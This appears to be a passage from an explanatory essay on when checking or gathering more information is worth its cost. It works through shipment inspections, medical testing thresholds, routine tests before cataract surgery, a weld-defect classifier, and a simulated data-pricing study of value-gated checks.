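| Reduce weighted variance | 1.59 | 72 |

Each rule did best on the error it was designed to reduce. The weighted rule did worse than random choice on ordinary squared error because it put its points on the high parts of the curve. Both rules used the same model and the same number of points, so the difference comes from which points they chose. The experiment measured only prediction accuracy, though, and predictions are often just an input to a choice between a few actions.

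Even many accurate labels may be of no use if they don't change the decision. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a variable *x*, such as the weather, which ranges from 0 to 8. The better route changes near *x* = 1. Data from days when *x* is above 4 would improve predictions of the second route's cost, but the right choice on those days is already clear. Liu recommends collecting data where *x* is between 0 and 2 instead.

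The example also shows that a better fit can lead to worse decisions. A straight line fitted by least squares follows the data closely overall but puts the switching point near 4. Another line fits much worse but puts the switching point near 1, so it leads to almost the best choice every day.

Liu turns this into a stopping rule for decisions with many options, such as finding the cheapest path through a network. The rule compares the margin of error around the predicted costs with how far those costs would have to move before a different path became cheapest. If the margin is smaller, further data about that case cannot change the choice. Checking a case with a narrow margin of error can therefore be more useful than checking one with a wide margin, if the first is much closer to the point where the choice would change.

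Measuring the distance to the nearest switching point can take a lot of computation. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler measure, which relies on the fact that multiplying all costs by the same positive number never changes which option is cheapest. Suppose two models predict the costs of a pair of routes. If one predicts 2 and 4 and the other 10 and 20, their predictions differ widely, but the first route is cheapest in both. If one predicts 5.0 and 5.2 and the other 5.2 and 5.0, their predictions barely differ, but the cheapest route changes. The method therefore rescales each model's vector of predictions to the same length and collects data where the rescaled vectors differ most. This removes disagreements about overall scale, although some that remain may not affect the choice.

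They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method eventually rules out every model that leads to worse decisions, with high probability. A standard method based on prediction error can fail to do this no matter how much data it collects. The two methods also measure error differently when training and discarding models, so the proof does not show that the choice of data alone makes the difference. In tests on diagnosing heart disease and assigning tasks to language models, their method needed substantially less data to make equally good decisions.

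Another approach is to measure uncertainty about which action is best. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin et al., 2021) considers a doctor choosing a patient's treatment using a model trained on earlier patients. The doctor can gather more data about how particular people respond to particular treatments. The usual information-gain rule might select data that barely improves predictions for this patient, or that improves them only for a treatment unlikely to be the best. The paper's rule instead selects data expected to reduce the entropy, or uncertainty, about which treatment is best. It led to more accurate decisions than existing methods on simulated and real data.

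This is much closer to a value gate, but it still leaves out how much better the best treatment is. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two treatments for each of two patients. For the first patient, the treatments are equally likely to be better, and the better one shortens recovery by a day. For the second, the doctor is 90% sure which treatment is better, and the better one shortens recovery by 60 days. The entropy over which treatment is better is 1 bit for the first patient and 0.47 bits for the second, but a perfect test would save the first patient half a day on average and the second patient six days.

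## How beliefs, stakes and reliability set the range where checking pays

At a fee of 5, the 70% inspection is worth buying at a prior of 0.8 but not at 0.5 or 0.87. We can find the exact limits by calculating the inspection's value separately for a buyer who would otherwise reject the shipment and one who would otherwise accept it.

### The two cutoffs

A buyer whose probability of soundness *p* is below the action threshold of 0.75 would reject the shipment without an inspection, for a payoff of 0. The inspection can help this buyer only by passing a shipment that they then accept. A sound shipment passes with probability 0.7 and brings 100, while a faulty one passes with probability 0.3 and loses 300. The inspection is therefore worth

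$$0.7 \times 100\,p - 0.3 \times 300\,(1-p) = 160p - 90$$

if this is positive, and nothing otherwise. It exceeds the fee of 5 when *p* is above 95/160, or about 0.594.

A buyer above 0.75 would accept the shipment. For this buyer, the inspection helps only by failing a shipment that they then reject. Rejecting a faulty one avoids a loss of 300, and rejecting a sound one gives up 100, so the inspection is worth

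$$0.7 \times 300\,(1-p) - 0.3 \times 100\,p = 210 - 240p$$

again if this is positive. It exceeds 5 when *p* is below 205/240, or about 0.854.

The buyer should therefore reject the shipment uninspected below 0.594, inspect it between 0.594 and 0.854, and accept it uninspected above 0.854. Before the fee, the inspection's value rises from zero at 0.5625 to a peak of 30 at the action threshold, then falls to zero at 0.875. It peaks there because the buyer is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so either result leads to a better choice. Further from the threshold, an unexpected result must first cancel out the buyer's existing reason to accept or reject.

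The value reaches zero at the two priors from which a result only just brings the buyer to the threshold. A pass multiplies the odds of soundness by 7/3, a fail multiplies them by 3/7, and the threshold is at odds of 3 to 1. A pass therefore reaches the threshold from prior odds of 9 to 7, a probability of 0.5625, and a fail reaches it from prior odds of 7 to 1, a probability of 0.875.

### How price and reliability change the range

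The same steps work for other payoffs. Let *G* be the gain from accepting a sound shipment, *L* the loss from accepting a faulty one, *r* the probability that the inspection is right, and *c* its cost. The inspection is worth its cost between

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{(1-r)L + c}{rG + (1-r)L} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{high}} = \frac{rL - c}{rL + (1-r)G}$$

If the first number is not below the second, no belief justifies the inspection. Its highest possible value, reached at the action threshold, is

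$$\frac{GL}{G+L}\,(2r-1)$$

which is 75(2*r* − 1) for the shipment. The table gives the range of priors where inspecting pays at three different fees.

| Inspection is right | Highest value | Fee of 5 | Fee of 15 | Fee of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 0.694 to 0.795 | never | never |
| 70% | 30 | 0.594 to 0.854 | 0.656 to 0.813 | never |
| 90% | 60 | 0.292 to 0.946 | 0.375 to 0.911 | 0.500 to 0.857 |
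| 100% | 75 | 0.050 to 0.983 | 0.150 to 0.950 | 0.300 to 0.900 |

A lower fee widens the range only up to a point. Even if the 70% reliable inspection were free, it would be worth nothing to a buyer whose belief is below 0.5625 or above 0.875. Only a more reliable inspection can help those buyers.

When a check is cheap and reliable, the range where it pays includes the most uncertain cases, so an uncertainty trigger does less damage. The trigger still can't match the range exactly. At a fee of 5, the 90% inspection is worth buying for a shipment that is 94% likely to be sound. An entropy cutoff low enough to include that shipment also includes one that is 6% likely to be sound, which the buyer should reject without inspecting.

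### Testing and treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors face the same choice when they can withhold a treatment, give it, or order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two cutoffs for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only if it is between the two. The formulas use the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment, so harm to the patient from an invasive test counts in the same way as the buyer's fee.

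If no test is available, there is just one cutoff, the action threshold. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, derive it from the expected utility of treating and of not treating. It equals

$$\frac{\text{harm}}{\text{harm} + \text{benefit}}$$

where the harm is what a healthy person loses by being treated and the benefit is what a sick person gains. With a harm of 300 and a benefit of 100, this gives the buyer's 0.75.

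In an example from the National Academies, a patient has a 90% chance of heart disease. An abnormal exercise test would raise this to 98%, and a normal one would lower it to 76%. A doctor who treats at any probability above, say, 50% would treat this patient after either result, so the test has no value for deciding on treatment.

De Rooij and colleagues report thresholds for patients with HIV who may also have tuberculosis. The estimates come from a South African study in which doctors saw hypothetical cases with varying probabilities of tuberculosis and said whether they would test, treat or do neither. The researchers estimated the action threshold from these answers, then used the accuracy of Xpert MTB/RIF, a rapid genetic test, to calculate the other two thresholds.

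| Patient | Testing threshold | Action threshold without a test | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient, stable | 8.2% | 79.6% | 97% |
| Inpatient, unstable | 0.08% | 3.4% | 23% |
| Outpatient, stable | 6.2% | 74.5% | 96% |
| Outpatient, unstable | 0.92% | 29.1% | 77% |

A stable inpatient and an unstable one might each have a 50% chance of tuberculosis. By these thresholds, the doctor should test the stable patient and treat only if the result is positive, but should treat the unstable one immediately. Although the doctor is equally unsure about both, the unstable patient has much more to lose from going untreated, so even a negative result would not justify withholding treatment.

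These ranges are as wide as they can be because the formulas that de Rooij and colleagues use leave out the cost of the test. The ranges correspond to the buyer's range of 0.5625 to 0.875 for a free inspection. De Rooij and colleagues warn that a costly or harmful test may not be worthwhile even for a patient within the range, and they expect this mostly for patients just above the testing threshold. In the shipment example, an inspection fee narrows the range at both ends.

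A bigger problem is that doctors report much higher action thresholds than calculations give. For tuberculosis that a microscope examination has missed, expected-utility calculations put the threshold at around 2% to 3%, but most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of tuberculosis and the test is as accurate as the one in the table. With an action threshold of 3%, the doctor should treat without testing anyone whose chance is above about 20%, including this patient. With a threshold of 50%, the doctor should test anyone whose chance is between about 2% and 89%, so this patient should be tested first.

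One possible reason for the gap is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by treatment than to one caused by withholding it. In a study from Rwanda, including the treatment's cost and the doctors' regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. Once the weights are set, a doctor can use the formula to decide which patients to test, but not to judge whether the extra weight is a mistake or a legitimate value.

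Fixed rules about testing can also go wrong by ignoring the prior probability. UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter, discusses the common argument that doctors should always follow a negative urine test with a laboratory culture, because the urine test misses 20% of infections. If a two-month-old boy has a 40% chance of infection, a negative result lowers it to about 13.5%, which may justify a culture. If his chance is 2%, a negative result lowers it to 0.4%, so doctors would need to culture about 250 such negative samples to find one infection.

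### When higher stakes favour declining

The stakes can be varied in the same way as the belief. Suppose the buyer is 80% sure that the shipment is sound, the inspection is right 70% of the time and costs 5, and a sound shipment is still worth 100. The loss *L* from accepting a faulty one now varies. Accepting the shipment without an inspection has an expected payoff of 80 − 0.2*L*. Inspecting it and accepting it only after a pass has an expected payoff of

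$$0.56 \times 100 - 0.06\,L - 5 = 51 - 0.06L$$

because 56% of shipments are sound and pass, while 6% are faulty and pass. Accepting immediately is better when *L* is below about 207. Inspecting is best from there up to 850. Above 850, its payoff is negative and the buyer should reject the shipment without inspecting it.

| Loss from a faulty shipment | Accept now | Inspect, then choose | Reject now | Best choice |
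|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 55 | 0 | Accept |
| 200 | 40 | 39 | 0 | Accept |
| 300 | 20 | 33 | 0 | Inspect |
| 600 | −40 | 15 | 0 | Inspect |
| 900 | −100 | −3 | 0 | Reject |
| 1,200 | −160 | −5 | 0 | Reject |

Inspection stops being worth its fee when mistakes become very expensive, because almost 10% of the shipments that pass are still faulty. If *L* is 900, then out of 100 inspected shipments, the 56 sound ones that pass bring in 5,600 and the 6 faulty ones that pass lose 5,400. That leaves a gain of only 2 per inspection, which doesn't cover the fee. If *L* is above about 933, accepting the shipments that pass loses money even if the inspection is free, so the buyer would reject everything and the inspection would be useless.

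Wang and colleagues prove that this three-regime pattern is general and use the result to design a checking procedure for AI agents. In their model, acting on a false stored fact incurs a loss of θ, declining incurs a loss of κ, and acting on a true fact incurs no loss. For a given belief and check, there are two cutoffs, θ₁ and θ₂. The agent should act if θ is below θ₁, check if θ is between the cutoffs, and decline if θ is at or above θ₂. If the check itself incurs too large a loss, the cutoffs coincide and the middle regime disappears.

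The shipment fits this model if losses are measured from the best outcome, a gain of 100. Declining then costs κ = 100, and accepting a faulty shipment costs θ = *L* + 100. Wang and colleagues also show that any range where checking pays must lie within

$$\frac{\kappa}{q_{\text{bad}}} \le \theta \le \frac{\kappa}{q_{\text{good}}}$$

where *q*<sub>bad</sub> is the probability that the fact is false after the check contradicts it, and *q*<sub>good</sub> is the probability that it is false after the check confirms it. Below the lower limit, the agent would act even after a contradiction. Above the upper one, it would decline even after a confirmation. For the shipment, these limits correspond to losses of about 171 and 933, and the fee narrows the range to between 207 and 850.

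In the earlier example of a stored address that is 90% likely to be correct, the check was worthless if using a wrong address cost less than twice as much as declining. Checking is also worthless if a wrong address costs more than 82 times as much as declining, because a 1.2% chance of error remains even after a source that is right 90% of the time confirms the address. The agent should then decline without checking. A score based only on the address's age, source and recorded confidence would be the same in all three cost ranges, so the agent could not use it to tell which one applied.

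A perfect check removes the upper limit because no faulty shipment passes. Inspecting first has an expected payoff of 80 minus the fee, however large *L* is. It therefore beats rejecting as long as the fee is below 80, the expected gain the buyer would give up by rejecting everything. If the fee is 80 or more, inspecting is never strictly better than both alternatives. The table uses a fee of 5 and shows how quickly the upper limit falls once the check can make mistakes.

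| Inspection is right | Accept without inspecting if *L* is below | Reject without inspecting if *L* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 308 | 538 |
| 70% | 207 | 850 |
| 90% | 72 | 3,350 |
| 99% | 29 | 37,100 |
| 100% | 25 | no limit |

A buyer who treats a 99% reliable inspection as perfect would keep accepting shipments that pass, even when a faulty one could lose the buyer 50,000 and rejecting them all would be better.

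The case for declining assumes that little is lost by doing so. In the model, the loss from one mistake grows while the loss from declining stays fixed. This suits a buyer who can walk away from a deal, but a doctor often cannot, because leaving a very sick patient untreated may be as dangerous as giving the wrong treatment. If the gain and the loss both grow tenfold and the fee stays at 5, the buyer should inspect anywhere between 0.566 and 0.873, a slightly wider range than before. Scaling up both makes the fee matter less, but it doesn't extend the range beyond the limits for a free check. A better inspection, or a second one, could also be worth buying where a single poor one is not.

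### Tests before cataract surgery

For many years, doctors routinely tested patients before cataract surgery, a very low-risk operation usually done under local anaesthetic. The tests cost Medicare an estimated $150 million a year, according to *Routine Preoperative Testing Before Cataract Surgery*, a summary by AHRQ, the US health agency that sponsored a trial of the practice. Cataract patients are mostly old and often have other illnesses, so abnormal results are common. The tests were therefore informative, but it was unclear whether the information did any good.

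In *The value of routine preoperative medical testing before cataract surgery*, Schein, Katz and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 19,557 planned operations on 18,189 patients to go ahead with or without a standard set of tests. The tests were an electrocardiogram, a blood count, and blood levels of salts, glucose and markers of kidney function. All patients had a physical examination and gave a medical history. The researchers recorded medical complications on the day of surgery and over the following week.

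| Complications per 1,000 operations | With routine tests | Without |
|---|---|---|
| During surgery | 19.7 | 19.2 |
| After surgery | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Overall | 31.3 | 31.3 |

The researchers also found no benefit when they divided the patients by age, sex, race, health or medical history. The Hospitalist's *Routine Preoperative Testing Before Cataract Surgery* notes that 5.9% of patients switched groups, mostly from testing to no testing. This would slightly reduce any real difference between the groups but is very unlikely to have hidden a large one.

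Cochrane's *Routine preoperative medical testing for cataract surgery*, a 2019 review, combines this trial with two smaller ones from Brazil and Italy. Across 21,531 operations, the testing groups had 353 complications and the others had 354. The odds ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.16, so the data can't rule out that testing prevents between four and five complications per 1,000 operations. Medicare patients had about 1.5 million cataract operations in 1996, so the estimated $150 million for testing comes to about $100 per operation. Even if testing does prevent that many complications, preventing each one would cost more than $20,000. The most common complications in the large trial were high blood pressure and irregular heartbeats that needed treatment.

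The obvious explanation is that the results rarely changed what doctors did, but the evidence for this is less complete than the evidence on complications. AHRQ reports that the researchers looked for surgery cancelled or postponed because of the tests and found none, and Cochrane found no difference in cancellations across two of the trials. None of the three trials reported other changes in care, such as different drugs or closer monitoring, so doctors may have made such changes without improving outcomes. Either way, the tests did not make patients measurably safer, but care would have to have stayed the same for this to be a direct example of a check that cannot affect the action.

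The large trial also provides little evidence about some patients. *Routine testing before cataract surgery did not reduce medical adverse events* lists exclusions including patients under 50, those having a general anaesthetic and those who had had a heart attack in the previous three months. Only three deaths occurred across all the trials in Cochrane's review, so the data can't show whether testing prevents deaths. The trials also compared policies, not individual tests. Doctors in the no-testing group still had a medical history and an examination, and Schein and colleagues recommended tests for patients who would have needed them even without surgery. That recommendation is close to a value gate, since the doctor orders a test when the result has a particular use.

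Some evidence also comes from other operations. *Barriers to reducing preoperative testing for low-risk surgical procedures* describes a review of trials of cataract surgery and various other same-day operations. The review concluded that routine tests did not affect clinical management or reduce complications.

Many doctors still ordered the tests. *Preoperative medical testing in Medicare patients undergoing cataract surgery* examined the records of 440,857 patients who had surgery in 2011. In the month before the operation, 53% had at least one test. Some would have had tests for other reasons, but spending on tests was 42% higher than the monthly average for the preceding eleven months. Whether a patient had tests depended mainly on which ophthalmologist managed the evaluation, and 36% of ophthalmologists ordered them for more than three quarters of their patients. A doctor following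 either a value gate or an uncertainty trigger would probably pay more attention to differences between patients. AHRQ suggests that some doctors order the tests because a hospital requires them or because they think a colleague wants the results.

### Testing a weld classifier

The clinical examples involve checking a fact about one patient. A firm can also check how reliable a method is before deciding whether to use it. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) studies a computer model for finding defects in X-ray images of welds. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a British regulatory standard for reducing risk.

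They compare three ways to assess the images. A human inspector can examine each one for £350, the model can classify them all, or a hybrid method can send an image to the inspector only if the model predicts a serious defect, either cracking or lack of penetration (where the weld metal does not reach the full depth of the joint). The expected costs include repairs and the consequences of missed defects.

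| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The firm can test the model further before choosing a method. Di Francesco and colleagues calculate the most this testing could be worth by assuming it would reveal the model's exact error rates. The value is highest for welds with lack of penetration, at up to £5,107 per 100 images, and zero for welds with no defect. They explain that the methods cost nearly the same for lack of penetration, so a small change in the estimated error rates could change which method is cheapest.

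The size of the gap is only part of the explanation, though. Further testing is worth nothing for welds with no defect, even though the two cheapest methods are just £49 apart there, the smallest gap in the table. When the model falsely reports a serious defect, the hybrid method pays an inspector £350 to catch the error, while the model alone would trigger an unnecessary repair costing at least £1,000, so the hybrid is cheaper than the model whatever the error rates are. Using the inspector for every image would be cheaper than the hybrid only if the model raised false alarms about most sound welds, and it did so for just 5 out of 77 in the original test.

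For lack of penetration, the gap is £1,152, but better information could plausibly close it. The model caught all 60 of these defects in the original test, but 60 is too few to rule out occasional misses. Each miss costs about £97,500 on average under the paper's assumptions. If further testing showed that the model missed fewer than about 1 in 270, using it alone would become cheaper than paying the inspector. That result is less likely for cracking, because the model missed 2 of the 64 cracks. Whether to gather more information therefore depends on the size of the gap relative to how far the information could move it.

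The £5,107 is an upper limit for an artificial case, since a firm choosing a method doesn't know which defects its welds have. Di Francesco and colleagues also assume that the inspector never makes a mistake. They find that when all three defects are equally common, the hybrid method becomes cheaper than the inspector once about 84.5% of the welds are sound. A project close to that percentage would probably gain the most from learning more about the model's errors, while one with almost no defects could use the hybrid method without further testing.

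## A value gate tested on pricing under uncertain costs

The buyer in the shipment example knows what each mistake costs and how often the inspection is right, but a business using a value gate usually has to estimate these figures from its own sales. *NH-CROP* tests a gate under these conditions, in simulated markets where a platform sells access to collections of text and sets each price before it knows what the sale will cost it.

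The cost here is whatever the platform loses by granting access. A collection may contain personal details, duplicated passages or text under a restrictive licence, and a short description often won't reveal them. Even a deliberate clean-up can miss a lot. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large set of web images and text, found credit card and passport numbers and estimated that an automatic face-blurring tool had missed 102 million images of real faces. A platform can learn more before a sale by reading fuller documentation, scanning a sample or running a small pilot, but all of these cost something.

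In each round of the simulation, the platform sees a buyer's task, such as classifying news stories, along with a data set that might help and a rough estimate of that data set's cost. It can pay for a better estimate. It then posts a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. If *p* is the price (not a probability, as in earlier sections), the platform earns

$$r = y\,(p - C) - c\,v$$

where *y* is 1 if the buyer accepts and 0 otherwise, *C* is the true cost of access, *c* is the fee for a check, and *v* is 1 if the platform checked and 0 otherwise. The platform pays the fee even if the buyer refuses.

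### From a rough cost to a price

For each data set, the platform keeps a best estimate of the cost, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for how unsure it is. The rough estimate and the result of a check both equal the true cost plus a random error, which is usually smaller for the check. The platform moves μ part of the way towards the latest figure, *z*:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu + \alpha z$$

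A check resets σ to a fixed value. Without checks, σ shrinks gradually to a floor, so rough estimates alone can never remove all the uncertainty. This is simpler than Bayes' rule, which would give more weight to a more accurate figure, because α is the same for rough estimates and checked figures.

The platform also has to estimate how likely the buyer is to accept each price. It fits a logistic model to past sales, using features of the task, the data set, the price and the cost estimate. It then adds a bonus, *b*, which is larger for combinations it has rarely tried. Adding a bonus of this kind is a standard way to make a learning system explore, but the total can exceed 1, which makes no sense as a probability. The paper's method therefore caps the estimate:

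$$\bar q(p, C) = \min\big(\hat q(p, C) + b(p, C),\; 0.8\big)$$

The researchers used separate validation runs to choose a cap of 0.8 from six options. That cap earned 0.0622 per round on average, while the others earned between 0.0512 and 0.0570.

The estimated revenue from a price is the capped chance of a sale times the margin:

$$R(p, C) = \bar q(p, C)\,(p - C)$$

The platform can choose any of ten prices, from 0.1 to 1.0, and compares three options:

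| Option | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|
| Price now | $\max_p R(p, \mu)$ |
| Price cautiously | $\max_p R(p, \mu + \lambda\sigma)$ |
| Check, then price | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_p R(p, s_k) - c$ |

The cautious option adds a multiple λ of the standard deviation to the cost. To evaluate the third option, checking, the platform draws *K* possible results *s*ₖ from its current belief about what a check would return. It checks only if this option beats the better of the other two by more than the margin γ.

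In a simplified example of the gate, the platform's best estimate of a data set's cost is 0.4, and a check is equally likely to return 0.2 or 0.6, so the standard deviation is 0.2. Buyers accept a price *p* with probability 1 − *p*. Without a check, the best price is 0.7, which earns 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on average. If the check returns 0.2, the best price falls to 0.6 and earns 0.16. If it returns 0.6, the best price rises to 0.8 and earns 0.04. Average earnings with the check are therefore 0.10, so the check is worth only 0.01, even though it changes the price every time. With a margin of zero, the platform should check at a fee of 0.005 but not at 0.02.

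Suppose the platform has the same belief about the cost of a second data set, but buyers want it so much that the estimated chance of a sale is 0.8 at every price. The best price is 1.0 whatever the check returns, so the check is worth nothing. σ is 0.2 for both data sets, so an uncertainty trigger, which the paper calls TPIV-UCB, would check both or neither.

The cautious option assumes a higher cost, which reduces the margin at every price. If the chance of a sale stayed the same, its estimated revenue could never be higher than that of pricing now. It can be higher only because the cost estimate is also an input to the demand model, which may predict more sales or add a larger bonus at the higher cost.

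### Results in five simulated markets

The first market, SYN-high, is entirely synthetic and has very noisy cost estimates. The next two, RP-base and RP-high-DV, use pieces of three public text collections: film reviews, news stories and messages labelled by emotion. The researchers based each piece's cost on a weighted score, with 30% for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, 25% for duplicated text, and the rest for sensitive content, licensing, quality and rarity. In the last two, UT-base and UT-high, a data set's value to the buyer depends on how much it improves a small text classifier. The researchers designed RP-high-DV so that cost information would matter more to the price, and UT-high so that useful data sets would often be costly.

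The table shows total revenue after access costs and fees, averaged over 30 runs. Each run lasted 420 rounds in SYN-high and 260 in the other markets. The "gated policy" is the full method, which can check.

| Market | Price now only | Price cautiously only | Gated policy, no cap | Gated policy, capped | Capped, checks disabled | Rounds with a check (capped policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
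| SYN-high | 20.05 | 20.00 | 23.88 | 25.45 | 25.68 | 2.6% |
| RP-base | 35.63 | 36.00 | 37.59 | 38.01 | 38.01 | 0 |
| RP-high-DV | 20.59 | 20.87 | 22.13 | 23.42 | 23.42 | 0 |
| UT-base | 4.96 | 5.45 | 5.09 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 0 |
| UT-high | 5.08 | 5.02 | 5.13 | 5.41 | 5.41 | 0 |

The capped gated policy earned 27% more than pricing now in SYN-high and between 6% and 14% more in the other markets. The difference was statistically significant in every market except UT-high. In UT-base, a platform that always priced cautiously did slightly better than the capped gated policy.

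Almost none of this came from checking. The capped policy checked about 11 times per run in SYN-high and never in the other four markets, so disabling checks there changed nothing. In SYN-high, disabling them raised revenue from 25.45 to 25.68. Without the cap, disabling checks lowered revenue from 23.88 to 23.82. The paper doesn't report a significance test for either difference, and both are small enough to be due to chance.

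The next table starts from a platform that only prices now and adds the parts of the method one at a time.

| Market | Choosing between the two prices | Adding the cap | Allowing checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYN-high | +3.77 | +1.87 | −0.23 |
| RP-base | +1.96 | +0.42 | 0 |
| RP-high-DV | +1.54 | +1.29 | 0 |
| UT-base | +0.13 | +0.31 | 0 |
| UT-high | +0.05 | +0.27 | 0 |

The paper emphasizes the cap, but choosing between the two prices contributed more in the first three markets. It isn't clear why this choice helps. In SYN-high, always pricing now and always pricing cautiously each earned about 20, while choosing between them earned almost 24. Since the cautious option can win only through the demand model, some of the gain may come from trying a wider range of prices rather than from being careful about costs.

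The cap's effect is also hard to explain. The paper's explanation is that the cap prevents excessive optimism about sales, which is especially harmful when the margin is uncertain. Preventing such optimism should help the simpler policies too, but the cap reduced their revenue in all five markets.

### What perfect information would have been worth

Cost information was useful in these markets, so a lack of anything useful to learn does not explain why the gate checked so little. A policy given perfect cost information for free, with the benefit of hindsight, earned 17.30 more than pricing now in SYN-high, 15.22 more in RP-base and 11.66 more in RP-high-DV. The capped policy without checks achieved only about a third of that improvement in SYN-high, a sixth in RP-base and a quarter in RP-high-DV.

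A better gate might not have earned all of the difference, since a real platform has to pay for its checks. The paper says only that the fee varied by market, but its other results suggest a fee of about 0.05. In the two UT markets, for example, free checks gained an average of less than 0.005 each, while paid checks lost about 0.047 each.

If the fee was also about 0.05 in SYN-high, checking in all 420 rounds would have cost 21, more than the 17.30 that perfect information was worth. A platform could still have profited by checking only in the rounds where it was most valuable, but it would have had to recognize them in advance. In the UT markets, the same fee was more than twice what the capped policy earned in an average round, so it's not surprising that never checking did well there.

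### Checks that changed the price but lost money

The researchers also examined individual checks. They included an "estimated-value trigger", a rule that uses an estimate of the check's value without first correcting it against past results. The table gives the share of checks that changed the price, the share that paid off, and the average gain per check after the fee.

| Market | Rule | Changed the price | Paid off | Average net gain |
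|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN-high | Gated policy | 80.5% | 14.0% | −0.028 |
| SYN-high | Estimated-value trigger | 51.4% | 1.0% | −0.045 |
| RP-base | Estimated-value trigger | 54.0% | 9.8% | −0.034 |
| RP-high-DV | Estimated-value trigger | 56.9% | 7.9% | −0.039 |
| UT-base | Estimated-value trigger | 46.9% | 0% | −0.047 |
| UT-high | Estimated-value trigger | 40.1% | 0% | −0.047 |

In RP-base, more than half of the trigger's checks changed the price, but fewer than one in ten gained enough to cover the fee. The inspection that was worth only 1.2 to a buyer 87% sure of the shipment fell short in the same way. A platform that judged checks by how often they changed the price would have thought this rule was working well.

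In SYN-high, 14% of the gated policy's checks paid off, compared with 1% of the estimated-value trigger's. This is some evidence that the gate can pick out useful checks, but its checks still lost money on average.

Another result weakly favours the gate. The researchers divided the rounds into thirds by how much the platform would have gained from knowing the true cost. In the top third of SYN-high rounds, the capped policy earned 0.0585 per round with checks allowed and 0.0503 with checks disabled. In the bottom third, it earned 0.0626 with checks and 0.0700 without. A platform would hope to see the gain in the top third, but that gain totals about 1.1 over 140 rounds, much more than 11 mostly unprofitable checks could have earned directly. It may be due to chance, or to the platform changing later prices because of what it had learned.

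The gate also missed some valuable checks. In one RP-base round, the estimated cost was 0.945 and the true cost was 0.075. The estimated gain from checking was 0.004, but the actual gain was 0.139. The platform estimates a check's value by sampling possible results from its own belief, so a badly wrong belief can make a useful check look worthless.

Even when checks were free, the policy earned less with them than without them. A version that paid no fee earned 36.81 in RP-base and 21.76 in RP-high-DV, while the uncapped policy earned 37.59 and 22.13 without checking. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the platform learns its demand model from limited sales and updates its cost estimates with a simple average instead of Bayes' rule.

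These losses are surprising because the same audit found that 66.9% of the free checks in RP-base paid off. The same percentage changed the price, and the two figures also match in the other four markets, so every price change counted as a gain. If the audit had measured actual sales, some changes would almost certainly have turned out badly, so it probably used the model's own revenue estimates. The true results of the checks may be worse than the table shows.

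### Training a gate on past checks

If the estimates of a check's value are poor, one solution is a gate that learns from earlier checks which ones tend to be profitable. The researchers built such a gate, CalVOI, and trained it on validation runs to predict whether a check would be profitable. Its inputs were available before the check and included the check's estimated value, the gap between possible prices, the uncertainty about the cost, and the task. The researchers also tried versions without some of these inputs.

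The next table compares these gates with the capped policy that never checks. The first two markets are versions of the same market with different fees, and cost information is especially valuable in both.

| Market | Gate | Revenue compared with never checking | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value, fee 0.005 | CalVOI without uncertainty inputs | +4.04 | 0.008 |
| High value, fee 0.005 | CalVOI with all inputs | +2.32 | 0.08 |
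| High value, fee 0.005 | Estimated-value trigger | −3.98 | 0.01 |
| High value, fee 0.02 | Best reduced version of CalVOI | +0.49 | 0.82 |
| High value, fee 0.02 | CalVOI with all inputs | −0.95 | 0.61 |
| RP-base | CalVOI with all inputs | −3.68 | 0.09 |
| RP-base | Estimated-value trigger | −14.96 | < 0.001 |

CalVOI helped only when information was both valuable and very cheap. Its advantage disappeared at a fee of 0.02. In RP-base it did worse than never checking, although that difference could be due to chance. It also did significantly worse in one of two further markets where the researchers used text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to measure how useful data was.

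The first two rows are the paper's best evidence that a value gate can choose profitable checks. They also suggest that uncertainty is a poor guide to which checks are worthwhile, since the gate did better when it couldn't use uncertainty. But +4.04 is the best result among several versions of the gate, in the most favourable market, so a new test would probably show a smaller gain. The researchers also don't report a statistical test of the difference between +4.04 and +2.32.

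The estimated-value trigger is also a kind of value gate, and it did worse than never checking even at the lowest fee. In RP-base it lost 14.96, about 40% of what the capped policy earned there in the main experiment. Fees alone are unlikely to explain this loss, because even 260 checks at a fee of 0.05 would cost only 13. Unless this experiment used a higher fee, the trigger's checks probably also led to worse prices.

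To test whether the gate's lack of checking in the UT markets depended on the simple classifier used to measure the value of data, the researchers measured that value again with a small transformer, a more modern kind of language model. The new values were almost uncorrelated with the old ones, and the share of data sets that improved the classifier fell from 67% to 21%. The capped policy still never checked, and CalVOI still earned less than never checking, though the difference was not significant in the eight evaluation runs.

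### The missing comparison with an uncertainty trigger

The paper presents the gate as an alternative to checking whenever uncertainty is high, but its main experiments don't compare the two directly. TPIV-UCB is listed as a baseline, but the main results have no row for it or for policies that always check or check at random.

The only results for the uncertainty trigger come from an earlier simulator with a different reward scale. In runs that varied the error in the rough cost estimates, the trigger became more useful only when that error was large, as a supporter of the trigger would expect. In runs that varied how much buyers' tasks differed, it did not consistently beat a platform that never checked. Raising the fee was disastrous for a policy that always checked. These results show that the trigger can fail, but not how it would have compared with the gate in the same market.

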